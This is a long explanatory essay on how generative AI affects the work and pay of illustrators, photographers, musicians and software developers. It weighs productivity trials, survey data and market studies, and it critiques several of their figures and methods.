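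Even the artists' advantage in specifying an image may not last. Eisenmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its prompts were about as good as the artists' at copying and better on average in the creative task, although humans produced all the best individual results. Current image generators often have a language model rewrite the user's prompt, which adds some of the artist's vocabulary to a client's six-word request.

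In optional comments on AI afterwards, 27 laypeople but only 9 artists were positive. Most of the other artists were critical or had mixed feelings. The artists were willing to use the technology. They had agreed to take part in an AI experiment and reported more experience with prompts than the laypeople did. They came from the researchers' professional networks, and about a fifth waived their fee.

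Artists' greater skill with image generators didn't make them like the tools more. One reason is that an illustrator needs to make something the client couldn't. Suppose a client needs a picture that scores at least 80 out of 100 for their purpose. Without a generator, the illustrator scores 90 and the client 10. With one, the illustrator scores 95 and the client 85. The illustrator's picture is still better, but the client no longer needs to hire anyone. Laypeople like this client have gained an ability they never had, which gives them a good reason to welcome the technology.

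A slight edge in writing 30-word prompts is also a poor substitute for skills that took two decades to acquire. Artists who object to how companies obtained the training pictures, or who simply enjoy drawing, would have no reason to change their minds even if they were excellent at prompting.

### Programmers who gained less, and liked it anyway

Early coding tools also helped the least skilled most. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a small web server as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 per cent faster. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that less experienced participants gained more. It also summarises a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which productivity rose by 26 per cent on average. Junior developers accounted for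 most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

Copilot narrowed the gap between junior and senior programmers, much as image generators narrowed the gap between laypeople and artists. A tool that brings juniors closer to seniors may annoy the seniors, but it doesn't let clients do without programmers.

A trial by METR in early 2025 suggested that expertise could even make the tools a hindrance. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract, which reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Yet the developers estimated that AI had made them 20 per cent more productive, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*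 (2026).

The slowdown finding is out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind today's models. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a slowdown was believable at the time of the trial but "much much harder to believe now". The developers' mistaken estimate is still relevant, because they thought well of a tool that was slowing them down. A programmer's goodwill towards AI is therefore weak evidence that it makes the programmer more valuable.

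METR began another experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original group now took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a separate analysis of the same data, estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that the developers had expected to go much faster with AI.

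These estimates are probably too low, because the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most were missing from the data. Some developers declined to take part because METR would have made them do half their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks developers were reluctant mainly because they had come to expect more from AI.

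The best evidence from 2026 comes from a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to see when they adopted each kind of tool. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete lines raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. The total gain was 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 per cent with agents that work alone. But the full set of tools raised the number of projects by only 50 per cent and finished releases by 30 per cent.

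The researchers think people have become the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage and equal weights, output is

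(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

This is good evidence that coding tools complement programmers, at least for now. The method is less reliable than a randomised trial, since developers may adopt a new tool just before starting a busy project. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing developers with similar recent activity, and they found no sudden difference between the groups before adoption.

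Experience also seems to matter more with agents than it did with tools that complete lines of code. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes a study of organisations using the coding program Cursor. Programmers with about six and a half more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6 per cent more often, whereas with the older tools, less experienced programmers had been more likely to accept suggestions. According to LeadDev, experienced programmers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan or an explanation. They may accept more of its code because they give it better instructions, but they could also be checking it less.

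### People who can't program

Vibe coding lets people make software without learning a programming language. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an app for managing school trips that its author built for herself and her colleagues. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool generate the app, tested it and corrected the faults, all in Romanian. The paper calls this proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, although the tool still makes significant mistakes. That is a lot to conclude from one app, especially as its author had first taken a Google AI course and used it to build a portfolio of more than 20 pieces. But building the app this way would have been much harder a few years earlier.

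People outside software are having similar success with coding agents to people who work in it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to infer each user's occupation from the transcript and judge whether they had got what they wanted. Among sessions that produced code, 34 per cent of those by people in software occupations were verified successes, meaning there was hard evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. For everyone else the figure was 29 per cent. With partial successes included, the figures rose to 89 and 88 per cent.

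Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to code. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce, and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for everyone from intermediate upwards. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the rest.

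Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in concluding that anyone can use it. The model in its study judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a smooth session could make the user look more expert. People also chose their own tasks, and an accountant's script is probably simpler than what a software engineer attempts in the same hour. A passing test or a grateful user doesn't show that the software keeps customer data safe.

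When everyone has the same task, knowing some computer science helps more. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students recreate or extend small web applications by instructing a model. The students could see the application but not its code. Their results correlated at 0.39 with their scores on a computer science test and at 0.29 with their writing scores. Taken separately, computer science accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in results and writing for about 8 per cent. Computer science still predicted success after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability. Since the students couldn't read the code, the knowledge must have helped them describe what they wanted or work out what had gone wrong.

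Recognising that generated code can be faulty is much easier than finding the fault. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups thought the code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look right but have deeper problems. About 45 per cent of the professionals said they always checked it before use, while the only people who said they never did were non-developers. When something broke, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the model again instead of debugging, or to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

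These habits are self-reported, and the groups were a little uncertain too. Of the 96 participants who could be matched to an earlier questionnaire, a quarter had put themselves in a different category four weeks before. The differences also seemed to come more from practice than from professional status. People who had vibe-coded for longer, or who wrote more code without AI, were less likely to ask the AI again instead of debugging, regardless of their group. A persistent amateur could presumably learn some of this, but nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI.

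Professional developers tend to avoid pure vibe coding for serious work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers directed agents closely and tested the results, and concludes that non-professionals would probably struggle to produce complex software by vibe coding alone. That conclusion was about 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

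### Is the programmers' protection wearing away?

Agents are taking over much of the steering and repair that clients used to need an engineer for. In Anthropic's data, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent in seven months. Over the same period, both software workers and other users succeeded more often, and the gap between them stayed at five points.

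A constant gap wouldn't protect engineers for long. Like the illustrator's client, someone who needs a program will ask whether their own version is good enough, and an engineer who could do slightly better may not be worth the fee. Engineers are best protected where clients can't recognise a dangerous fault, as with the pottery teacher's customer list. Better agents might remove even that protection by making such faults rare. The teacher still couldn't check the site, but would have less reason to worry about it.

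So far, vibe coding seems to have produced many programs that nobody would have paid an engineer to write. Of the non-developers Fawzy and colleagues surveyed, 65 per cent vibe-coded for hobby or creative purposes and only 17 per cent for production work in their jobs. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several of the largest app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. Marketplace figures would not include a school-trips app shared among a few co-workers, so they may miss the kind of software that non-programmers are best placed to make.

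As the skill needed to get usable code has fallen, programmers' opinions of AI tools have worsened only some of the time. In Stack Overflow's surveys, favourable views became less common in 2025, as agents spread, and fell furthest among people still learning to program, whose most valuable skill is the basic coding that agents now do. We would expect this from Autor and Thompson's account. But agents then became much more capable, and programmers' opinion of the tools improved slightly. The developers who turned METR down knew better than most how much an agent could do, and they objected to working without one.

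## Lost commissions in illustration, photography and music

The developers who refused to work without an agent treated it as a complement, a tool that makes its user more valuable. Many illustrators fear substitution, in which a buyer uses the tool instead of hiring someone. An image generator can have both effects on the same illustrator, who may finish commissions faster by generating rough backgrounds, then lose the next commission to a client who generates the whole picture.

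Artists can also lose work when clients don't replace them with AI. If illustrators used the tools to draw faster and clients didn't use them at all, there might still be less work for illustrators. That depends on how many more pictures people buy when pictures become cheaper.

### When cheaper pictures mean less work

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose each illustrator can produce twice as many pictures in the same time, and competition halves the price. If the elasticity is e at every price, buyers order 2^e times as many pictures. Each picture takes half as much labour as before, so the labour needed changes by a factor of

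2^e / 2 = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Pictures ordered, as a multiple of the old number | Labour needed, as a multiple of the old amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Total spending on pictures changes by the same factor as labour. In this simple case, illustrators earn as much per hour as before, and the loss falls on those who can't find enough work. At an elasticity of 0.5, 29 per cent of the work would disappear without any fall in hourly pay.

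The elasticity is low where buyers need a fixed number of pictures. A publisher with twenty novels on its list needs twenty covers, even if the illustrator's fee halves. Cheaper covers might make a few more novels worth publishing, but not many, because if the cover accounts for 5 per cent of what a book costs to produce, halving its price makes the book only 2.5 per cent cheaper to produce. Demand can grow more where people would like pictures but go without them. Someone who plays fantasy games may think £200 is too much for a portrait of their character, but order several at £20.

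The formula holds only if illustrators make every picture. If buyers generate a share s of the pictures themselves, the labour needed is multiplied by (1 − s) × 2^(e − 1). Even with an elasticity of 1.5, illustrators lose work once buyers generate more than about 29 per cent of the pictures. Illustrators can therefore have less work even when people use far more pictures than before.

### Illustrators who say they lost work

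In 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, surveyed 549 illustrators. Forty-six per cent had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 per cent in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration in the previous year, and 22 per cent had lost over half of that income. These figures come from *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 that drew on The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (2026). In its report, the association warned against blaming AI for the whole decline, because the economy was weak and creative budgets had been shrinking for years.

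AI had also changed the commissions that illustrators still received. Sixty-two per cent had found generated images in a client's brief or visual references. Thirty-one per cent had faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27 per cent had faced shorter deadlines. Clients had asked 36 per cent to copy, alter or redraw a generated picture. Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, adds that comic artists were among those who lost work and among those hired to redraw or refine generated art. Illustrators are still paid for this work, but the client has already used AI to settle what the picture will show.

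An illustrator who never hears back from a client usually can't tell whether the client generated a picture, hired someone else or dropped the project. The 46 per cent is therefore the share of people who believe they lost work to AI. Some of them may be mistaken, and people outside that group may have lost commissions to AI without knowing it.

The way the Association of Illustrators recruited respondents probably raised the figure. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, listed reduced fees, style imitation and unauthorised use of work before asking any questions, and said the answers would support campaigning and talks with government. The association welcomed people unaffected by AI and asked readers to pass the survey on to illustrators, agents and teachers. But an illustrator who has just lost a commission has more reason to spend ten minutes on it than one who is busy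 with work.

Even moderate self-selection of this kind could inflate the figures. Suppose 30 per cent of all illustrators had lost work to AI, and those illustrators were twice as likely to respond as the rest. They would then make up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46 per cent, of respondents. If the same bias applied in 2025, the true share would have risen from about 19 to 30 per cent, so the trend could be real even if both published figures are too high.

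The increase could also come partly from a change in who answered the survey. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 per cent had lost work to AI, compared with 36 per cent of the others. Since the overall figure was 46 per cent, roughly two in five respondents must have belonged to the first group. If that share was smaller in 2025, the change in respondents would account for some of the increase.

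In a survey of British comics creators, 36 per cent of the 689 respondents believed or knew that they had lost work or income to generative AI, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*. The survey also asked about matters such as public funding, so people angry about AI had less reason to respond in disproportionate numbers. Comics and illustration are different markets, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the illustrators' reported losses as a product of how respondents were recruited.

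### Photographers' losses and the trouble with averages

About 600 members of Britain's Association of Photographers, a fifth of its membership, answered its January 2026 survey. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026), 58 per cent had lost commissioned work to generative AI, the same share as in 2025. The average loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900.

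Accounts of the earlier surveys don't quite agree. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives 30 per cent for September 2024 and an increase of "21 per cent" by February 2025. Even if that means 21 percentage points, the February figure would be 51 per cent, not 58. The share may therefore have kept rising during 2025.

The average loss that respondents reported rose by 142 per cent. The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) misstated this as income being "down by 142%", which is impossible because income can't fall by more than 100 per cent. Respondents' income rose by 10 per cent in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*.

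Photographers may have lost income to AI even though their incomes rose. A photographer whose income rose from £50,000 to £55,000 might have earned £60,000 without competition from AI. Photographers who lost the most may also have left the association, which would raise the average income of those who remained. But estimating these losses involves a lot of guesswork, because photographers have to imagine what they would have earned without AI. One member blamed AI for a fall in turnover of between £50,000 and £100,000, but admitted that it was hard to quantify.

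A few very large losses can pull an average far above what most people lost. If nine photographers each lost £2,000 and a tenth lost £331,000, the average would be £34,900. The illustrators' survey included a more useful breakdown. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in a year, two fifths at least £5,000 and nearly a quarter at least £10,000. The median loss in that group was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, a serious sum for a freelancer but far below the photographers' average.

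Multiplying an average loss by a whole membership makes the estimate even less reliable. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) puts members' total losses at £104.7 million, which is exactly the average loss of £34,900 multiplied by 3,000 members. Those members include students, assistants, agents and businesses. Even if all 600 survey respondents were included in the average, their combined losses would be £20.9 million. The other £83.8 million is attributed to members who didn't respond.

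The press release also said that the number of pictures photographers licensed to clients had fallen by 65 per cent. PhotoWorkout gives totals of roughly 1.8 million for 2025 and 628,000 for 2026, and averages of 10,500 and 4,800 per person. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 171 photographers in 2025 and 131 in 2026, so part of the fall seems to come from fewer people answering the question. The average per person still fell by 54 per cent, but the figures don't show how much of that drop AI caused.

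### Japanese freelancers fear more than they have lost

A much larger survey in Japan used a stricter measure of loss. The Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 responses online in October 2025. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 9.3 per cent of respondents had lost between 10 and 50 per cent of their income to generative AI over the past year, and another 2.7 per cent had lost more than half. About 71 per cent of respondents drew for a living, most of them as illustrators, according to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*.

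The gap between the 12 per cent who lost income in Japan and the 46 per cent who lost work in Britain is smaller than it looks. A British illustrator who lost one commission out of thirty would count among the 46 per cent, but that loss would be too small for the Japanese figure. The British figure is also newer. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that in a smaller survey of about 300 Japanese creators in March and April 2026, 22 per cent said generative AI had reduced their income in the past year, most often because companies placed fewer orders. Because the two Japanese surveys had such different samples, the rise from 12 to 22 per cent is only weak evidence of a trend.

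Almost 89 per cent of the Japanese freelancers regarded generative AI as a threat to their livelihood, about seven times as many as reported a substantial financial loss. Respondents to a British survey by Queen Mary University of London were also more pessimistic about AI's future effects than about what they had experienced so far, according to the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings*. If substitution explains most artists' hostility, it must do so largely through expected losses. Expected losses are a good reason to oppose AI, but artists may also have objections unrelated to money.

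### What happened when generated pictures entered a market

Records of orders and sales don't rely on artists to guess why a client disappeared. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used a leak to study commissions on a large Chinese platform. On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI launched its image generator, hackers stole the model and released it. People in China, who until then had little access to such tools, could suddenly generate anime-style pictures for almost nothing.

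Because the leaked model could produce only animation-style images, Zhang and colleagues compared orders for character paintings in that style with orders for wallpaper designs, which they expected the leak not to affect. They analyzed 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023, using the same difference-in-differences method that Kim and colleagues used on Pixiv. The two markets had moved in parallel before the leak.

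They report that the average price of a character painting fell by 64 per cent, the number of orders rose by 121 per cent and total revenue rose by 56 per cent. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because revenue would then have fallen by about a fifth (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80). The figures fit together as changes in natural logarithms, since −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57, which is close to the reported 0.56. If so, the price fell by about 47 per cent, orders rose to more than three times their old level, and revenue rose by about 75 per cent.

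On that reading, the elasticity of demand was about 1.9 (1.21 / 0.64), high enough for lower prices to increase total spending. But the extra orders came mainly from individuals buying cheap pictures for personal use, and a larger share of cheap orders lowers the average price even if no artist cuts a fee. The price, number and revenue of commercial orders stayed relatively stable. We would expect roughly this pattern if companies have fixed needs and individuals had been going without pictures they wanted.

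Artists who had joined the platform before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders after it, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these artists benefited most. They earned more as a group, but the study doesn't measure how long they worked. An artist who drew everything by hand and took on a proportionate share of the new orders would have drawn three times as many pictures for 75 per cent more money. Artists who used the leaked model would have fared much better. The data also end less than five months after the leak, before many clients could have learned to make their own pictures.

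Pixiv's illustrators lost part of their audience to the same generator. But generated pictures compete more directly with the finished work that Pixiv's visitors look at than with the particular pictures that customers of the Chinese platform ask artists to make.

Stock images, which photographers and illustrators make in advance for businesses and journalists to license, are finished work of this kind. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock-image platforms, which began to accept labelled AI pictures in December 2022. The paper treats each search keyword as a separate market. The platform kept AI pictures out of markets for images containing brand names because of legal worries, and the paper compares the markets that admitted them with similar ones that didn't.

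| Monthly outcome in markets that admitted AI pictures | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Active artists | up 88%, about 940 more |
| Active artists not using AI | down about 23%, or 230 |
| New images | up 78%, about 4,900 more |
| New images made without AI | about 800 fewer |
| Total sales | up 39% |

Sales of pictures made without AI fell substantially, even though the whole market grew. Sales by newcomers using image generators exceeded the market's total growth. The number of new images also increased twice as fast as sales, and each picture became less likely to sell.

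Goldberg and Lam attribute the growth to better quality and more variety. Buyers weren't responding to lower prices, because the platform charges the same price for every image. By their measures, variety rose by 28 to 35 per cent and the predicted appeal of new images by about 2 per cent. Pictures made without AI also improved, which suggests that weaker artists left. Some of that improvement would happen in any market that drove out its least successful sellers.

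Photographers of people kept more of their business. A stock image of a recognisable person needs a signed model release, which is harder to provide for a generated face. Generated and conventional images coexisted in the markets for pictures of people, while far more artists left the markets for landscapes, objects and other subjects. Small niche markets moved almost entirely to generated images.

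The study shows that buyers will choose generated pictures over conventional ones when offered both, and that a market can push artists out even as it grows. It covers finished pictures sold at subscription prices, so it doesn't establish what happens to a children's book or an advertising campaign. Freelancers in other fields have been affected too. According to Goldberg and Lam, several before-and-after comparisons, including one by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, found the largest effects in easily automated writing and coding jobs.

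### Musicians and background music

Library music, which composers record in advance for videos, advertisements and broadcasts, is the part of the music business most like stock images. A video maker who needs two minutes of cheerful guitar will often accept many different tracks. If a generator produces one that fits, a composer loses a licence fee. Music for a café or a shop is similar, because the owner mainly wants something pleasant that doesn't distract customers. A band with a following is much safer, since people buy tickets to see those particular musicians.

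Substitution on streaming services works differently because listeners don't pay for each song. A service typically puts part of its revenue into a pool and divides it roughly in proportion to listening. A musician's payment is then

pool × (the musician's streams / all streams)

If generated music takes 2 per cent of all listening and the royalty pool stays the same size, other musicians lose 2 per cent of their payments on average. Payments depend on the share of listening rather than the number of songs on the service, so counts of generated uploads are a poor guide to lost royalties. A million songs that nobody plays cost musicians nothing directly, although they may make a new band harder to find. Even the share of listening can be misleading if fraudsters use software to play their own generated songs.

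Listeners to sleep or study playlists may not notice or care who made a track, so composers of that kind of music probably have the most to lose. Streaming services can also save money by replacing these composers' tracks with music that is cheaper to license, which gives them a reason to use generated music even if subscribers never asked for it.

Musicians' actual losses are harder to establish than photographers'. Five British creators' organisations said in a joint report on generative AI in January 2026 that musicians had reported their incomes dropping by half, according to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026). It's unclear how many musicians reported this. The organisations were campaigning for changes to copyright law, and a halved income could also reflect fewer concerts or the loss of one large client. In the PRS survey, as Harteam Moore reported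 it, songwriters and composers were worried about a danger to their livelihoods rather than money already lost.

American government data provide better evidence about income, and show no collapse among composers up to 2024. *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, by Makridis, gives music directors and composers the highest score for exposure to AI, about 0.70. The score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could perform or help with. Disc jockeys score about 0.50 and dancers only 0.04. The more exposed artistic occupations did not do worse than the others, which suggests that AI did not quickly destroy composers' incomes.

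But this is weak evidence about song generators. A language model can help a composer with lyrics or arrangements, whereas Suno produces the finished recording. Song generators only reached the public on a large scale in 2024, the last year of the data, so the result doesn't reflect any customers that composers of library music may have lost since then.

### Why artists' earnings haven't collapsed overall

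Makridis used several sources to compare artistic occupations more and less exposed to generative AI, before and after late 2022. Wage statistics from American employers for 2017 to 2024 showed slightly better earnings in the more exposed occupations, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of those occupations had weaker employment growth in 2023. In a household survey that includes freelancers, exposed artists' earnings rose modestly in 2023 but lost part of that gain in 2024.

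These results rule out a sudden collapse in pay across the arts during those years, but illustrators could still have suffered serious losses. The employers' statistics cover payroll jobs, and illustrators often work on commission. The Queen Mary survey found that generative AI was hurting freelancers and self-employed workers disproportionately. People who leave art for another job also drop out of the earnings figures for artists, so average earnings may stay steady even as the profession shrinks.

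The exposure score is another weakness, because it measures what language models can do. An occupation that image generators had hurt badly might count as less exposed, and its losses would then make the more exposed occupations look better by comparison. The method also can't detect harm that affects all artists equally. Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, cautions against taking the results as reassurance and expects damage to appear in hiring, contracts and bargaining before wages.

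Losses on the scale that Japanese freelancers reported would also be hard to see in average income. Suppose 9.3 per cent of artists lose between 10 and 50 per cent of their income, 2.7 per cent lose between half and all of it, and everyone else earns the same as before. If they all started with equal incomes, the average falls by between 2 and 7 per cent. A good year for advertising could offset a fall of that size.

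Artists in exposed occupations also worked more total hours from 2022, and their hours stayed high through 2024. The change in hours was clearer than the change in earnings. If someone earns the same amount for 5 per cent more hours, their hourly pay has fallen by nearly 5 per cent. Makridis suggests that AI may lead to more versions and coordination before it raises pay. The illustrators' complaints about generated briefs and pressure on fees fit that explanation, although the rise in total hours could also mean that artists had found more work.

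Most of the creative workers in Envato's November 2026 survey used AI every day, but only one in four reported any financial gain, as May notes. If AI tools were a strong complement for artists, those who used them should be earning more. Some of those who reported no gain may have only kept up with competitors who also used AI, or passed the time saved on to clients as lower fees.

Employers still seem to want creative workers. Adobe compared American job advertisements six months apart and found that postings for creative professionals had risen and that more of them listed AI skills. Adobe calls the change redistribution rather than replacement. But the comparison covers only a short period and leaves out commissions. A company could hire a designer who uses AI and stop ordering pictures from five freelancers, and Adobe's data would record only growth.

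## Jobs and pay in software

For decades, the number of software engineering jobs grew while new tools made engineers faster. If programmers welcomed AI because they expected this to continue, their approval should depend on whether it does. Since 2024 the evidence has become less reassuring, mainly for people looking for their first job.

### Why better tools might mean more engineers

High pay makes a tool worth buying even if it helps only a little. If an engineer costs an employer £100,000 a year and a coding agent costs £5,000, the agent pays for itself if it raises the engineer's output by 5 per cent. But high pay also gives the employer a strong reason to want fewer engineers, so high pay protects engineers only if there is enough extra work.

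There is probably a lot of unmet demand for software, because companies go without programs that would be useful but cost too much. A hospital might expect a program that refills cancelled appointments to save it £60,000. It would not commission the program at £100,000 but would at £50,000. As with illustrations, cheaper software means more work for the people who make it only if the elasticity of demand is above 1.

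In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) argues that demand for software has been that elastic for decades. From 2003 to 2025, the amount of software produced per American developer rose by 150 per cent after adjusting for prices. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year, so the number of developers grew too. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, output per developer has risen by 6.0 per cent a year, up from 3.9 per cent before. Over the same period, the number of American developers has risen by more than 400,000, reaching a record 2.5 million in February 2026.

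This is weaker evidence of elastic demand than it looks. People also bought more software because they got smartphones and because shops moved online, and much of that would have happened at the old prices. And when faster tools raise output per developer by 6 per cent a year, total output has to grow by more than 6 per cent a year to create any jobs.

Bessen accepts that the pattern could end. Textile employment grew for more than a century while machines took over most of the work of making cloth, until people had nearly all the cloth they wanted. Software jobs could also disappear if machines produced software without human labour. Bessen thinks that for now people have to design new products and check that the code does what the design requires. Employers also want someone they can call when a system fails.

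In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) regard programming as a good test of predictions about AI and jobs because AI's abilities are most advanced there. The results so far are mixed.

### Slower job growth and far fewer vacancies

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) counted a broader group than Bessen did. Their "coders" work in any occupation where programming is an important skill, and make up about 3.7 per cent of American workers. Their number grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 per cent a year afterwards. In the industries that rely on coders most, such as software publishing and computer systems design, growth stopped.

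The number of developers in Bessen's data grew by about a fifth in just over three years, while the broader group barely grew. One reason may be that some of the new developers are doing work similar to that of computer programmers under a newer job title. Bessen notes that the occupation called "computer programmer" has been shrinking for decades.

Vacancies fell much more than employment. Crane and Soto cite figures from the job site Indeed showing that openings for software developers dropped by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Openings then stayed roughly flat from 2024 and had risen slightly by early 2026. Companies were mostly keeping their engineers and hiring fewer new ones, which is much worse for a graduate than for someone with ten years in the same job.

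The trend in coders' average pay did not change in 2022. This is only mildly reassuring, because the average rises when companies hire fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and AI

ChatGPT appeared in an unusually bad year for software companies. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it harder for companies to borrow and expand. People were spending less time online as the pandemic eased, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta. A tax change also made American companies spread their deductions for software development over five years instead of deducting the whole cost at once.

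The collapse in vacancies therefore had many causes other than AI, and most of it happened before coding tools could do much more than complete lines of code or answer questions. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, describes two papers that found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations fell after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT's release.

Crane and Soto tried to remove the effect of industry-wide trouble. They estimated how fast coder employment would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders in its workforce:

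predicted growth = Σ sᵢ × gᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of all coders who work in industry i, and gᵢ is the growth of that industry's other employment. Suppose 40 per cent of coders work in an industry that shrinks by 5 per cent, and the rest work in industries that grow by 5 per cent. Predicted growth is then 1 per cent. If the number of coders actually falls by 2 per cent, something specific to coders must account for the other three points.

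Crane and Soto found that after November 2022, coder employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than before, beyond any slowdown in the industries that employ coders. Over three years, this amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. They don't conclude that 500,000 people are unemployed, because most would have found other work. The gap widened significantly only in mid-2024, which fits AI as a cause better than a rise in interest rates two years earlier.

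But the method removes only shocks that affect every job in an industry equally. A company short of money may cancel new projects before it cuts customer support, which would reduce its proportion of coders even if AI had no effect. The tax change also made developers in particular more expensive, although the slowdown appeared even in industries with few coders, where the change should have mattered less. When Crane and Soto used a narrower or wider definition of coders, about half of the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

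Over-hiring also explains part of the stagnation. Employment in coder-intensive industries grew unusually fast during the pandemic, and by 2025 it was back to about its pre-pandemic trend. If employment stays flat for several more years, over-hiring will no longer explain the stagnation.

AI could also reduce hiring before it replaces any work. Recruiting and dismissing people is expensive, so a company that expects much better agents next year may leave a position unfilled now. AI would then have caused the fall in hiring even if the agents turned out worse than expected.

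### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), first published in August 2025, which used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) later extended the study to June 2026.

The study follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to language models. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff. The researchers then compared employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

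Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. The first version of the study reported 13 per cent for that month, but it used a different method, so that figure isn't comparable with the 19 per cent. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group rose by 4 per cent.

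Sivan, who writes a newsletter on AI, cites the first version of the Canaries paper as showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 per cent between October 2022 and July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, still showed large declines for this group in July 2026. It also showed modest declines for slightly older developers and growth for the rest.

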